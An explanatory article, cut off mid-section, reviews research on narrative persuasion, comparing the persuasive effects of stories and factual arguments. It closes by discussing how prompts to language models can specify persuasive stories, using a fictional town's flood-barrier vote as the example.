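# Narrative Persuasion by Language Models: Requesting Stories, Their Effect on Belief, and the Drift into Fiction

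## What is narrative persuasion, and how does a story differ from an argument?

Narrative persuasion is a change that a story causes in what people believe, feel or intend. Health campaigns use it when a former smoker describes quitting, and advertisers, charities and trial lawyers used it long before anyone studied it. Psychologists and communication researchers began studying it in earnest around 2000. For decades before that, research on persuasion had dealt mostly with speeches, editorials and other open advocacy. The subject now includes language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can write a story supporting almost any claim within seconds.

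### One claim in two forms

Suppose someone wants householders to buy a carbon monoxide alarm. An argument for it might run:

> Every home with a gas boiler should have a carbon monoxide alarm. A faulty boiler can give off the gas, which has no colour or smell, so nobody in the house will notice it. The first symptoms, headache and nausea, are easy to mistake for flu. The gas can kill people in their sleep. An alarm costs less than a boiler service and usually gives warning in time to get out.

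A story for the same claim might run:

> On the second night of the cold spell Dilys Pugh woke with a headache and blamed the flu that was going round. Then she heard her son being sick in the next room, and when she stood up to go to him her legs gave way. She had almost decided to lie down again until morning when the alarm her brother had nagged her into buying went off in the hall. She dragged the boy downstairs and out onto the frozen lawn. At first light a gas engineer pulled a jackdaw's nest out of the boiler flue.

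An argument is a text that supports a claim with reasons and evidence. The first text states its claim in the opening sentence, and a sceptic can check or dispute each of the reasons that follow. A story, or narrative, is a text in which particular agents go through connected events over time. The second text never tells the reader to buy anything. It describes an alarm going off and a mother and son getting out, and the reader draws the conclusion. Green and Appel (2024), in *Narrative Transportation*, a long review of the field, define narrative similarly, by its characters, events that follow one another in time, and causal links between those events. They contrast this with the lists of assertions common in expository writing.

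Someone prompting a language model can ask by name for four parts of a story, called the story elements. The protagonist is the character the story follows, here Dilys. The stakes are what she could lose, which is her life and her son's. The obstacles are what stands in her way, here symptoms that look like flu and legs that won't hold her up. The resolution is the outcome, good or bad. A text can lack some of these elements and still be a story. For example, an account of an uneventful train journey has a protagonist and a sequence of events but little at stake.

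Fiction is a story whose people or events are invented. Dilys Pugh does not exist, so her story is fiction. If she had existed and the night had gone that way, the same five sentences would be a true story, and nothing in their form would show the difference. Most later theory starts from the experiments in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives* (Green and Brock, 2000), which used a true story. It was adapted from a passage in Sherwin Nuland's *How We Die* about a young girl whom a psychiatric patient stabs to death in a shopping mall. In these experiments, labelling a story as fact or fiction generally made no difference to how absorbed readers became or what they believed afterwards.

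An argument can also use a story as evidence. On ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue them out of it, one user wrote that "be yourself" is useless advice. Another replied that they had stopped putting on an act only after their parents, friends and finally a date had all told them to be themselves. The first user then said they had changed their mind. *ARGUS* (Nabhani, Pianzola and colleagues, 2026) uses this exchange as its opening example and reports that annotators found a story in 43% of the 620 posts and comments they read. That figure doesn't represent the forum as a whole, because the team had picked the 100 discussions in which a story-detecting program flagged the largest share of comments.

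In *Actual Minds, Possible Worlds*, the psychologist Jerome Bruner (1986) argued that stories and arguments differ in kind. Arguments convince people of their truth and stories of their lifelikeness, he wrote, and the two are verified in different ways. The forum reply shows that one text can do both, but Bruner's distinction still explains why fiction can persuade. If a reader asks only whether a sick and frightened person would behave as Dilys does, an invented story passes that test as easily as a true one.

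### Measuring how story-like a text is

Seven students with some training in narrative theory annotated the ChangeMyView comments, and they often disagreed about whether a comment contained a story. Their agreement was 0.40, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when Nabhani and colleagues split the comments at random into two sets, the ranking of annotators from strictest to most lenient was the same in both. People seem to have different thresholds for calling a text a story, which is a good reason to measure how story-like a text is by degree.

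Narrativity is that degree. Johnson, Ash and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data*, trace the idea to literary theory of the 1990s and identify three dimensions common to the main theories of narrative: agents, events and the making of a world. Piper and Bagga (2025), in *NarraDetect*, turned these into ratings and had people score about 400 short passages. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, use the same ratings and take their average:

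narrativity = (agency + events + world) / 3

Each rating runs from 1 to 5. The agency rating depends on whether one or two central figures are involved in all the action. A text that jumps from one entity to the next scores low, even if each of them does something. The events rating depends on whether the word "then" fits easily between the sentences. The world rating depends on whether everything happens in a single space that a reader can imagine being in. A fairy-tale "kingdom" can be enough, with little description. Under these instructions, the two texts about the alarm might score as follows.

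| Text | Agency | Events | World | Narrativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1.67 |
| Story | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |

The argument has no central figure, and its subject moves from homes to a gas, symptoms and a device. It scores 2 for events because a leak, an illness and a warning come in an implied order, and 2 for world because it includes a house, though not a specific one. In the story, Dilys is present or close by in every sentence, and the word "then" could be inserted almost anywhere. Another rater's scores might differ by a point on any of these measures.

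Liu and colleagues had three language models, whose ratings closely track human ones, score more than 13,000 passages. The average scores were in the order one would expect: 1.36 for legal texts, 1.73 for philosophy, 3.55 for memoir and 4.54 for fables. The measure does not depend on whether a passage is true, so memoir can score well above the midpoint. It also does not directly measure stakes, obstacles or resolution, so the uneventful train journey could score nearly as high as Dilys's night. A passage can also score higher on some of the three dimensions than on others. In the ChangeMyView sample, only 8.7% of comments reached even a middling score for world, so people who tell stories while arguing apparently say who did what but leave out most of the setting.

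### How a story should change a belief

Green and Brock called a reader's absorption in a story transportation, a state in which attention, mental imagery and feeling all focus on the events of the story. They took the idea from the psychologist Richard Gerrig, who compared a reader to a traveller who goes some distance from home, loses access to parts of it and returns somewhat changed. Their questionnaire has 15 statements, such as "I was mentally involved in the narrative while reading it". Readers rate each on a seven-point scale, for a total between 15 and 105. A statement about noticing activity in the room is scored in reverse. Four of the statements are about how vividly the reader pictured a particular character or place, so researchers have to rewrite them for each new story.

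According to the theory, a reader of the alarm story may experience transportation, picturing the dark house and worrying about the boy while becoming less aware of the room around them. The reader may also experience identification, temporarily adopting Dilys's perspective and goals and losing some awareness of themselves. The two often increase together, but they are distinct. Green and Appel cite a meta-analysis of 16 health studies in which first-person stories produced more identification than third-person stories, with no significant difference in transportation.

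Counterarguing is raising mental objections while taking in a message. A reader of the alarm story could object that most boilers never leak, that a yearly inspection would probably have found the nest, and that one lucky family proves nothing about alarms in general. Green and Brock give several reasons why an absorbed reader is less likely to think of these objections. Following a theory of the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, they assume that people believe what they read by default and that disbelief takes a separate effort. An absorbed reader has less attention to spare for that effort and less desire to interrupt the story to make it. Stories also give readers fewer cues to criticize, since they usually come as entertainment and often leave their point unstated.

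A story leaves the reader with story-consistent beliefs, which are beliefs that fit its events whether or not the text stated them. After reading about Dilys, someone might agree more strongly that every home with a boiler needs an alarm. The same reader might also come to think that carbon monoxide poisoning is common, though a single case is almost no evidence of that.

Fewer objections cannot be the whole explanation, because something must also move belief in the story's direction. Green and Brock suggest two possible causes. A vivid story resembles direct experience, which strongly shapes attitudes, and a reader attached to a character may give weight to what that character believes or goes through. Slater, Rouner and Long (2006), in *Television Dramas and Support for Controversial Public Policies*, raise the same problem with their own theory and suggest another cause. A drama about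 a murder can make public safety feel more important to viewers, who may then judge a policy such as the death penalty by that value.

Persuasion by reasons works differently, at least in theory. The standard account is Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model, where elaboration means careful thought about the merits of a message. A reader who elaborates on the alarm argument checks it against other knowledge, such as what alarms cost, how often boilers fail and whether the one at home is electric, and rejects the reasons that fail the check. A reader with little interest or time relies instead on shortcuts, such as whether the writer seems to be an expert. Green and Brock call elaboration divergent, because it connects the message to the reader's other knowledge, and transportation convergent, because it focuses thought on one thing. If that is right, the quality of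 the reasons should matter less in a story than in an argument, and stories should be most useful to a persuader whose reasons are poor.

Slater and Rouner (2002), in *Entertainment-Education and Elaboration Likelihood*, extended Petty and Cacioppo's model to entertainment-education, the practice of building health or social messages into soap operas and other popular drama. They proposed that absorption in the story and responses to its characters should suppress counterarguing among people who disagree with the message, and that a viewer's prior involvement with the topic should matter less than it does with an argument. Four years later, Slater and colleagues restated the theory, reasoning that people watch drama for pleasure, which requires a suspension of disbelief that is incompatible with critical scrutiny. They expected counterarguing to be "almost eliminated", and derived the testable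 prediction that people's opinions would depend less on their political ideology just after they had watched a relevant drama.

*Does the Story Matter?* (Devasia, Zhao and Lee, 2025) reports that Slater and Rouner came to hold an even stronger version of the claim, in which transportation and counterarguing are mutually exclusive. On this view, a reader who objects cannot have been sufficiently transported. If this is treated as a definition, no evidence could refute the theory. Researchers can test the claim only if they measure transportation and counterarguing separately.

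In 2008, Emily Moyer-Gusé treated counterarguing as one of several forms of resistance. Her entertainment overcoming resistance model also covers reactance, the irritation people feel when a message seems to tell them what to do, and selective avoidance, which is skipping messages that contradict their beliefs. According to Devasia and colleagues' summary of the model, transportation and identification weaken all three. A householder who would throw away a safety leaflet might well finish a story about a woman who wakes up ill in the night.

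Later work has qualified the idea that absorbed readers leave the real world behind. Green and Appel, one of whom devised the original theory, now say that transportation rises and falls during a story, and they cite a study in which people who were more transported also thought more about themselves and the real world. Readers can also argue with a character while absorbed in the story, for instance when the character defends something harmful. This fits poorly with the strict claim that readers cannot be absorbed and object at the same time. The milder claim, that absorbed readers object less to the story's own message, remains a question for experiments.

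### How a language model comes to write either one

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights. Developers set the weights in two phases. In the first, pre-training, they run text through the model, cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. If the token that follows had probability p, the model's error, or loss, is −log p. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of about 0.7, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6. The training procedure then shifts the weights slightly to lower the average loss, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The text includes novels, court judgments, news reports and forum disputes, so the trained model can continue a story as readily as an argument.

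A prompt is the text that someone gives a model when using it. It changes the text the model has to continue, but not the model's weights. A single word in the prompt can greatly affect the output. Liu and colleagues wrote 450 pairs of prompts that were identical except that one asked for a story and the other for an explanation. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that Meta released in 2024, produced texts with an average narrativity of 3.5 when asked for a story and 1.7 when asked for an explanation. The study also located the parts of several models whose activity tracks narrativity.

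The Llama model in the study had only been pre-trained. When asked for a story about competition for water, it began one text with "I wrote a story about a man who lived in a desert." That sentence could plausibly follow such a request on the internet, but it is an odd way for an assistant to carry out an instruction.

Post-training turns a text predictor into a model that answers prompts. Developers train the model on example answers, many written by people, that show the form a good reply should take. They also have a person or another model pick the better of two replies to the same prompt, then train the model to make replies like the preferred ones more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts like the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from an exact check, such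 as whether a program passes its tests, or from a second model's opinion of the text. There is no exact check for whether a story is good or an argument is convincing, so training on those tasks depends mostly on judgement.

### How studies report an effect

Experiments on persuasion usually ask people how far they agree with a statement, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Suppose people who read about Dilys average 70 on the statement about alarms, while people who read something unrelated average 62. The story's effect is the difference, 8 percentage points. This is also a 13 per cent rise over 62, which sounds larger but is a different quantity. The comparison group matters as much as the unit. If readers of the alarm argument averaged 69, the story's effect would be 8 points compared with the unrelated text but only 1 point compared with the argument.

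Other studies use scales from 1 to 7, or count pledges or donations, and their raw differences do not line up. Researchers therefore often divide the difference by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread around their average:

effect in standard deviations = (average with the story − average without it) / standard deviation

If answers on the 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25, the 8-point effect is 0.32 standard deviations. By a common convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.32 means that the average reader of the story agrees more strongly than about 63% of those who did not read it. Studies can rank differently in points than in standard deviations. For example, a shift of 8 points is only 0.25 standard deviations when answers vary widely, with a standard deviation of 32, while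 a shift of 6 points is 0.4 when most people give similar answers, with a standard deviation of 15.

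## Do stories written by people change beliefs more than facts do?

A story can change people's beliefs without changing them more than plain facts would. Comparing the story of Dilys Pugh's alarm with an unrelated text, or with no text, shows how much the story changes beliefs, but not whether the argument for alarms would have changed them as much. People who recommend storytelling often cite such comparisons as evidence that stories persuade better than facts.

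### Stories against silence

The standard reference for stories against silence is a meta-analysis, a study that averages the results of many experiments and usually gives the more precise ones more weight. Braddock and Dillard (2016), in *Meta-analytic evidence for the persuasive effect of narratives*, expressed each effect as a correlation, r, which is 0 when the story makes no difference. With two groups of equal size, a correlation converts into standard deviations as follows:

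effect in standard deviations = 2r / √(1 − r²)

Braddock and Dillard found correlations of 0.17 for beliefs, 0.19 for attitudes (how favourably people feel about something), 0.17 for intentions and 0.23 for behaviour. These are equivalent to about 0.35, 0.39, 0.35 and 0.47 standard deviations. The figure for beliefs comes from 37 studies with 7,376 people, but the figure for behaviour comes from only five studies with 978 people.

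*Can stories change us?*, a summary by the consultancy The Decision Lab, puts the total at 74 studies and describes the comparison groups as "non-narrative (control) interventions", which a reader could easily take to mean leaflets or lectures. O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021), in *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, left Braddock and Dillard's work out of their review because its comparison groups had received either no message or an irrelevant one. The correlations therefore show that telling a story persuades people more than giving them no relevant message.

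The largest meta-analysis so far, *The persuasive effects of narrative entertainment* (Rahmani, Montano and colleagues, 2025), covers radio, television and film but no written stories. It combines 77 comparisons from randomized experiments with 24,380 participants. In 63 of these comparisons, the control group received no message or an unrelated one. The average effect of stories was 0.24 standard deviations across all outcomes and 0.32 for beliefs. Dramas commissioned to persuade did no better than ordinary entertainment (0.23 against 0.24). Only four studies measured how important viewers considered an issue, which is too few to test the suggestion by Slater and colleagues that a crime drama works by making public safety feel more important.

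The effect depended heavily on where people encountered the story. It averaged 0.32 in laboratories and 0.28 online, but only 0.11 in field experiments, where the data are also compatible with no effect. Laboratory participants have to watch, while a family listening to the radio can talk over it. The effect also shrank over time in almost every study that measured it in both the short and long term. The averages differed less by timing than by setting, at 0.27 immediately afterwards and 0.20 when researchers waited between a week and two years, but those two averages came from different studies.

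### Stories against facts

Only 14 of the comparisons that Rahmani and colleagues collected tested a story against a non-story message with equivalent information. In these, the story's average advantage was 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.13 to 0.60). Because the interval includes zero, there may be no advantage. For beliefs alone, the estimated advantage was 0.008.

The similarity between this 0.23 and the 0.24 for stories against no message doesn't show that non-stories do nothing, because the two averages come from different sets of experiments and the one against facts is far less certain. Factual messages probably change beliefs about as much as stories do, since a story moves beliefs by 0.32 compared with no message and by almost nothing compared with a factual message.

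*Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) pooled 14 studies that compared a single story with a non-story message, both immediately and after a delay. Its estimates are more precise and show the same gap between beliefs and other outcomes. In the table, an asterisk marks an effect whose confidence interval excludes zero.

| Outcome | Story against silence, Rahmani and colleagues | Story against non-story, Rahmani and colleagues | Story against non-story, immediate, Oschatz and Marker | Story against non-story, delayed, Oschatz and Marker |
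|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.32* | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Attitudes | 0.28* | 0.44 | 0.17* | 0.19* |
| Intentions | 0.30* | 0.11 | 0.16* | 0.13* |
| Behaviour | 0.21* | 0.14 | not measured | 0.15* |
| All together | 0.24* | 0.23 | 0.14* | 0.16* |

Oschatz and Marker also tested whether transportation, the reader's absorption in the story, explains the advantage. Stories absorbed people more than non-story messages did, but absorption was only weakly linked to persuasion. Of the immediate effect, about 0.01 came through absorption and 0.13 did not. After a delay, the effect through absorption was no longer detectable. The test was weak because few studies had measured absorption, but it gives little support to the theory that absorption explains most of the advantage.

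The effect of the next story is also hard to predict from an average, so O'Keefe and Hoeken calculated prediction intervals, which estimate where the effect in a new, similar study would fall. Across 34 comparisons of stories with non-stories, the average correlation was 0.067, or 0.13 standard deviations in favour of the story. This average was reliably above zero, but the 95% prediction interval ran from a non-story advantage of 0.22 standard deviations to a story advantage of 0.49. If the effects follow a bell curve, about four in five new studies would favour the story.

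Most ways of wording a message are this unpredictable. O'Keefe and Hoeken reviewed 30 such choices, including humour, metaphor and fear, and for 28 of them the prediction interval included effects in both directions. One of the two exceptions was the amount of evidence. Messages with more evidence were about 0.46 standard deviations more persuasive than messages with less, and the whole prediction interval was above zero. Adding evidence is therefore a safer choice than switching to a story, although no experiment in the review compared the two directly.

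### Why the comparisons disagree

Stories lose most of their persuasive advantage when they are compared with statistics. Ma and Nan (2025), in *The persuasive effects of narratives*, examined 30 systematic reviews and found that stories were generally more persuasive than other non-story messages, which could be leaflets, lectures or lists of reasons, but that the evidence comparing stories with statistics was mixed. An early meta-analysis of 15 investigations by Allen and Preiss (1997) found statistics more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.10. When O'Keefe and Hoeken reanalysed the data with a method that lets the true effect vary from study to study, the correlation fell to 0.04, with a confidence interval that included zero.

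Whether stories or statistics persuade more also depends on the outcome measured. Zebregs, van den Putte and colleagues (2015), in *The differential impact of statistical and narrative evidence*, found that statistics had more influence on beliefs and attitudes, and stories more influence on intentions. They argue that this is because statistics, beliefs and attitudes mainly involve thinking, while stories and intentions have more to do with feeling. This seems plausible in the alarm example. To judge whether carbon monoxide poisoning is common, a person needs a rate, which a story about one family doesn't provide, but when deciding whether to buy an alarm this weekend, they may be moved more by the thought of their own child being sick in the next room. Choi, Chen and Guo (2025), in *Narrative Versus Statistical Evidence in Environmental Persuasion*, report a similar division for environmental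 messages. Stories increased people's sense of risk and their intention to act, while statistics affected attitudes under some conditions.

Attitudes fit this account less well, since Oschatz and Marker found that stories changed them more. However, they compared stories with non-story messages in general, and nearly all their studies were about health. In *When poignant stories outweigh cold hard facts*, Freling, Yang and colleagues (2020) concluded from 61 papers that anecdotes persuaded more than statistics when emotional engagement was high, as with a severe threat, a health issue or something that affected the reader personally. Statistics persuaded more when the threat was mild, the subject was not health or the consequences fell on other people. By this rule, a story should persuade readers better than statistics about a gas leak in their own house, but less well about another town's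 parking rules.

Oschatz and Marker found that stories had a persuasive advantage over facts of 0.14 immediately and 0.16 after a delay, a difference that was not statistically significant. The delays averaged two months and never exceeded six. Some theorists had predicted that the effect of stories would fade faster because readers think less about the reasons, while others had predicted that it would grow as people went on thinking about the characters. The results showed neither pattern.

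The evidence conflicts on whether stories persuade better in print or in audio and video. *Impact of narratives on persuasion in health communication* (Shen, Sheer and Li, 2015) found that audio and video stories were more persuasive than non-stories, but that printed stories had no significant effect. In Oschatz and Marker's smaller set of studies, print had a larger effect than audio and video immediately after exposure (0.23 versus 0.08), though the difference could be due to chance.

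Conditions like these may explain past results better than they predict new ones. For 15 of the 30 choices, O'Keefe and Hoeken had enough studies to repeat their analysis within particular conditions, such as one type of audience or topic. Of the 93 resulting prediction intervals, 90 still included effects in both directions. Combining two conditions at a time did not help, so a persuader who knows the topic and the audience still can't be confident that a story will change beliefs more than facts would.

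### Three sets of experiments

Stories may be more effective at changing prejudice than other beliefs. Rahmani and colleagues found somewhat larger effects on prejudice than on other subjects, though the difference was uncertain. In field experiments published in 2020, the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman had 230 canvassers talk with 6,869 American voters about unauthorized immigrants or transgender people. In the first experiment, on immigration, some canvassers used only arguments. Others used the same arguments and also told the voter a story, asked for one in return and listened without judging. The conversations with arguments alone had no detectable effect, while those that included an exchange of stories reduced exclusionary attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, and the reduction lasted at least four months.

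That effect is small, but it is unusually durable for a single conversation with a stranger. The design does not isolate the story, because voters who exchanged stories also got a sympathetic listener and a chance to talk about their own lives. Either of these could have produced the effect, and a written story offers neither.

The psychologist Emily Kubin and her colleagues compared personal experiences with facts in 15 studies published in 2021, including surveys, face-to-face conversations about guns and an analysis of comments on YouTube videos about abortion. People respected political opponents more when they supported their views with personal experiences than when they cited facts. Experiences of harm increased respect the most, apparently because wanting to avoid harm seems rational even to opponents. Greater respect is not evidence of persuasion, although advocates of storytelling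 sometimes cite these results that way, because a gun owner can think better of a shooting survivor and still oppose gun control.

*(Un-)scientifically Spun* (Banerjee and Momsen, 2025) uses the word "narrative" more loosely, for a short text that ties facts together and leads to a conclusion. Banerjee and Momsen had ChatGPT write six passages of about 95 to 155 words. Two described benefits of carbon dioxide, two described harms, and two suggested that the sun might be responsible for climate change but left the question open. Each pair had one passage in a scientific style and one in a chatty style. The chatty passage on benefits begins "CO2 is like plant food, ya know?" None of the six has a character or a plot, so all would score low on narrativity, the degree to which a text is story-like.

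Each of 2,346 American adults read one passage. Before and after reading, they rated how harmful current levels of carbon dioxide are for the environment, from 0 to 100. The passages about harms raised the average rating from 64 to 70. Those about benefits lowered it from 65 to 46, a drop of about 0.65 standard deviations. The inconclusive passages barely changed it.

Style mattered much less than content. The chatty passage on benefits lowered ratings by 20.5 points and the scientific one by 16.5, a difference that could plausibly be chance (p = 0.06). The evidence for an effect of style was a little stronger among people who were less worried to begin with, whose ratings fell by 15 points after the chatty version and by 10 after the scientific one. The passages on harms showed no overall difference between the styles.

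Banerjee and Momsen had no control group that read nothing, and they asked the same question twice within minutes, so some participants may have given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The inconclusive passages offer a partial check, because ratings barely changed after people read them. Participants could then do a tedious number-spotting task in which each correct page might earn €3 for a carbon-offset charity, and neither the content nor the style of the passages consistently affected how much they did. A one-sided selection of facts can evidently shift stated beliefs a long way without a story, and without making people act differently.

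### Degrees of story on ChangeMyView

Experiments usually compare a story with a non-story. Nabhani and colleagues instead asked whether persuasion increases with narrativity. They trained small language models on comments their students had annotated, then scored 963,253 comments posted on ChangeMyView between 2013 and 2015, long before researchers covertly posted AI-written comments there. The person who posts an opinion on the forum awards a delta to any comment that changes their mind. About one comment in 90 earned a delta.

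A comment whose narrativity was one standard deviation higher had 57% higher odds of earning a delta, after controlling for its length and differences between users. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. An increase of this size would raise a 1.1% chance to roughly 1.8%, so even a very story-like comment usually did not earn a delta.

The features that best define a story were only weakly associated with success. Comments that scored one standard deviation higher on agency, meaning they had clear central characters, had only 3% higher odds of success. The increase was 6% for a clearer sequence of events and 82% for curiosity, the sense that something about past events is missing. Suspense was associated with 16% higher odds and surprise with 11% lower odds. A comment might make readers curious without telling much of a story, so the overall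 correlation may be due more to withholding information than to characters and plot.

None of this shows that adding a story to a comment would make it more persuasive. Someone who posts about dating advice invites personal stories, and may also be easier to persuade than someone who posts about monetary policy. The statistical model allows for some posters being easier to persuade than others, but assumes this is unrelated to how many stories their posts attract. People who reply with stories may also know more about the subject because they have lived through it.

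Another problem is that many of the losing comments were probably quips, follow-up questions or replies to other commenters that never tried to change the original poster's mind. The losing comments cluster at very low narrativity, and the median comment on the forum is 59 words long. A serious attempt at persuasion would look more story-like than those comments even if its story had no effect on belief. Adjusting for length removes only part of that difference. Two earlier studies of the forum, one of them by members of the same team, found weaker links between stories and deltas. To establish cause, researchers would have to post comments with the same content and randomly decide which ones include a story.

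### What to expect from a model's story

If readers respond to a machine-written story as they do to a human one, it should have an effect of 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations in an online experiment, compared with no message, and a smaller effect when people come across it in daily life. Its average advantage over an argument with the same information should be about 0.1 to 0.15 standard deviations, mostly in attitudes and intentions, with little or none in beliefs about facts. A story should work best on health and personal threats, and perhaps on prejudice.

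A story probably does not need to be true to persuade people. Braddock and Dillard got mixed results when they compared fiction with non-fiction, and The Decision Lab reports that they found no difference for intentions. In Oschatz and Marker's studies, the advantage over non-story messages was 0.07 for fiction and 0.09 for non-fiction immediately afterwards, and 0.08 and 0.11 after a delay. The last of these differences was statistically significant, but only four of the studies used non-fiction. A model would therefore lose little persuasive power by inventing its characters.

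The strongest alternative to a model's story may be an argument by the same model. A human campaigner has to look up each fact, while a model can produce dozens in seconds, and adding evidence is one of the few things that reliably makes a message more persuasive. A story of the same length has less room for evidence because it also has to describe people and places.

Stories could still have an advantage that these experiments cannot detect, because the researchers chose what each participant saw or read. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main strength of stories may be attracting people who would avoid an open argument, but the evidence for that is unsettled. In *Investigating the impact of narrativity on the congeniality bias*, Wimmer, Richter and colleagues (2026) let people choose between texts about migration. In the first of two experiments, with 548 participants, the preference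 for texts that matched their existing views was stronger for stories than for expository texts, which is the opposite of what a persuader would want. The second experiment gave a different result.

The expected advantage of stories over facts is also small enough to miss in an experiment. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, researchers need about 800 readers for each version. With 200 readers for each, they would miss it about 70% of the time.

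## How is a persuasive story specified in a prompt?

A user can ask a language model for a persuasive story in one word or plan the story over a page or more. A short request leaves almost everything to the model, including whom the story follows and how it ends, while a longer one specifies more of these details.

Suppose the fictional riverside town of Harnby is about to vote on a flood barrier. Each household would pay a levy of £48 a year for 12 years to fund it. A campaign group wants a short story that persuades residents to vote yes. The three prompts that follow are illustrations, and nobody has tested them on readers.

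### A strategy label

The loosest request names a strategy and leaves everything else open:

> Persuade a resident of Harnby to vote for the flood-barrier levy. Use storytelling.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared whole strategies in this way in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They had 19 language models discuss political issues with British adults and randomly assigned each conversation one of eight prompts. One prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could. Others asked for a particular approach, such as presenting facts and evidence, or drawing out the person's views before arguing. They summarize the storytelling approach as "sharing personal experiences and building compelling narratives". This describes how to persuade but leaves the characters, events and ending to the model.

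A loose instruction suits a conversation. The conversations in the study averaged seven turns, and a model that has to respond to whatever the other person writes may have little use for a fixed plot. But a model has no personal experiences to share, so if it takes that part of the instruction literally, it has to borrow someone else's or make one up. A made-up person or experience presented as real in an argument is invented testimony, which the Harnby label does not rule out.

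The label also fits a story that has little to do with the levy. A model could write about a widow who loses her photographs in a flood and takes comfort when her neighbours help her clean up. The story is about flooding and might be moving, but a resident could finish it thinking that Harnby needs kind neighbours rather than a levy.

*Style over Story* (Jung, Choi and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about which elements of a story models focus on when they can choose. The researchers wrote 200 story constraints, each 15 to 20 words long, divided equally among style, setting, character and event. Style covers voice, tone and manner of narration, while event covers the plot and its order in time. In the main version of the task, a model saw all 200 constraints in random order, without group labels, and picked 20. Six commercial models did this 2,880 times in total.

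They picked style constraints 1.78 times as often as event constraints, setting constraints 1.28 times as often, and character constraints about equally often. A typical selection of 20 would therefore include about seven style constraints, five setting constraints, and four each for character and event.

Compared with a basic instruction, asking for creativity led models to pick 29% fewer character constraints, 19% fewer event constraints and 36% more setting constraints. Asking for technical quality, including a coherent plot, made no clear difference to how often they picked event or character constraints. Models preferred style constraints under all three instructions, but the strength of this preference varied by model. GPT-4.1 picked 64% more style constraints than Gemini did.

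The models in this task only chose from a list and justified their choices; the researchers did not ask them to write stories or persuade anyone. A model that picks few plot constraints might still plot a story well, and models released since 2025 may choose differently. The result is still a reason to spell out the events in a prompt for a persuasive story. Whether a flood story supports a levy depends on who does what and what happens as a result, and a model with a free choice may focus more on tone.

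### Naming the story elements

A fuller request specifies each of the four story elements:

> Write a story of about 250 words that persuades residents of Harnby to vote for the flood-barrier levy.
>
> Protagonist: a cobbler with a shop on Weir Street who voted against the levy because of the cost.
>
> Stakes: his stitching machine, which he cannot afford to replace and cannot work without.
>
> Obstacles: the river rises overnight, the machine is too heavy to carry upstairs, and sandbags failed in the last flood.
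>
> Resolution: the barrier that the levy paid for keeps the water out of the street.
>
> Persuade through the events, without stating a lesson.

The prompt should give the protagonist's situation and connection to the decision, to help readers identify with them. The cobbler's "no" vote lets a resident who resents the levy take his side without first agreeing with the campaign. If the prompt doesn't specify a protagonist, the model may write about the council, then the river, then residents in general. Such a text would score low for agency, and the reader would have no character whose goals they could adopt. It also helps to specify the point of view, since first-person stories tend to produce more identification.

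The stakes should be something specific that this person could lose. They aid transportation, because a reader who wants to know whether the machine survives has a reason to keep picturing the shop. They may also make flooding feel like a more important issue. Without stakes, the account of the cobbler's night only describes the rain. But if they are too high, and the river kills half the town, residents who remember the last flood mainly for ruined carpets will start to object.

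Obstacles keep the outcome in doubt, which should help hold the reader's attention. They can also answer objections before the reader raises them. A sceptic may think that sandbags would be cheaper than a barrier, so the story can show that sandbags have already failed. If the cobbler could carry the machine upstairs, the reader would notice the easy solution and might begin counterarguing. But an obstacle is also a claim about the world. If sandbags worked well in the last flood, this story misleads people about what they are voting on.

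The prompt has to specify both the story's outcome and its cause, because the resolution largely determines which story-consistent beliefs readers take away. Without this instruction, a model could end with the cobbler watching the sunrise and reflecting on what matters in life.

These links between elements and mechanisms come from theories of how stories persuade. They are a reasonable guide to writing a prompt, but no experiment on prompts has established them.

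### An ending that depends on the levy

A story supports an action only if the outcome would have been different without that action. The campaign group can check this by removing the barrier from a draft, or adding it to one in which the town voted no, and asking what would happen to the machine.

| Ending | With the barrier | Without the barrier | What the story supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rain stops before the river reaches the shop | Machine survives | Machine survives | Neither side |
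| Six neighbours carry the machine upstairs | Machine survives | Machine survives | Knowing the neighbours |
| The barrier closes and the street stays dry | Machine survives | Machine lost | Voting yes |
| The town voted no and the river floods the shop | Machine survives | Machine lost | Voting yes |
| The river pours over the top of the new barrier | Machine lost | Machine lost | Voting no |

The version in which the rain stops can have the same cobbler, machine and frightening night, and it could be just as absorbing. It might even win votes by making floods feel important. But it would work equally well as an advertisement for insurance, or for moving the shop uphill, because it gives no reason to prefer the barrier.

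An unhappy ending can support the levy as well as a happy one, provided the story makes clear that the barrier would have been high enough to hold back this flood. Otherwise, the reader learns from the ruined shop only that floods do damage.

The ending must also depend on the levy, because a resident who expects the national government to pay for a barrier anyway can accept every event in the story and still vote no. The prompt for Harnby therefore specifies that the levy paid for the barrier. Even then, a story about one cobbler's night can't show how often the river floods, or whether protection is worth £576 to each household over 12 years, so those questions need an argument.

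### Supplying the facts

If a prompt names only the story elements, the model has to invent the river's height, the barrier's reach and the town's history of flooding. The campaign can instead supply the facts that the story must contain.

In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future*, Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) used a climate simulator's projections for 2050 to describe two futures, one in which the public had supported a package of climate policies and one in which it had rejected them. Some American parents read each future as a bulleted status report. Others read it as a letter from 2050 that GPT-4 had written in the voice of either an unnamed person or the parent's own child. For the child's letters, parents first gave the child's name, age, gender and location and picked an avatar.

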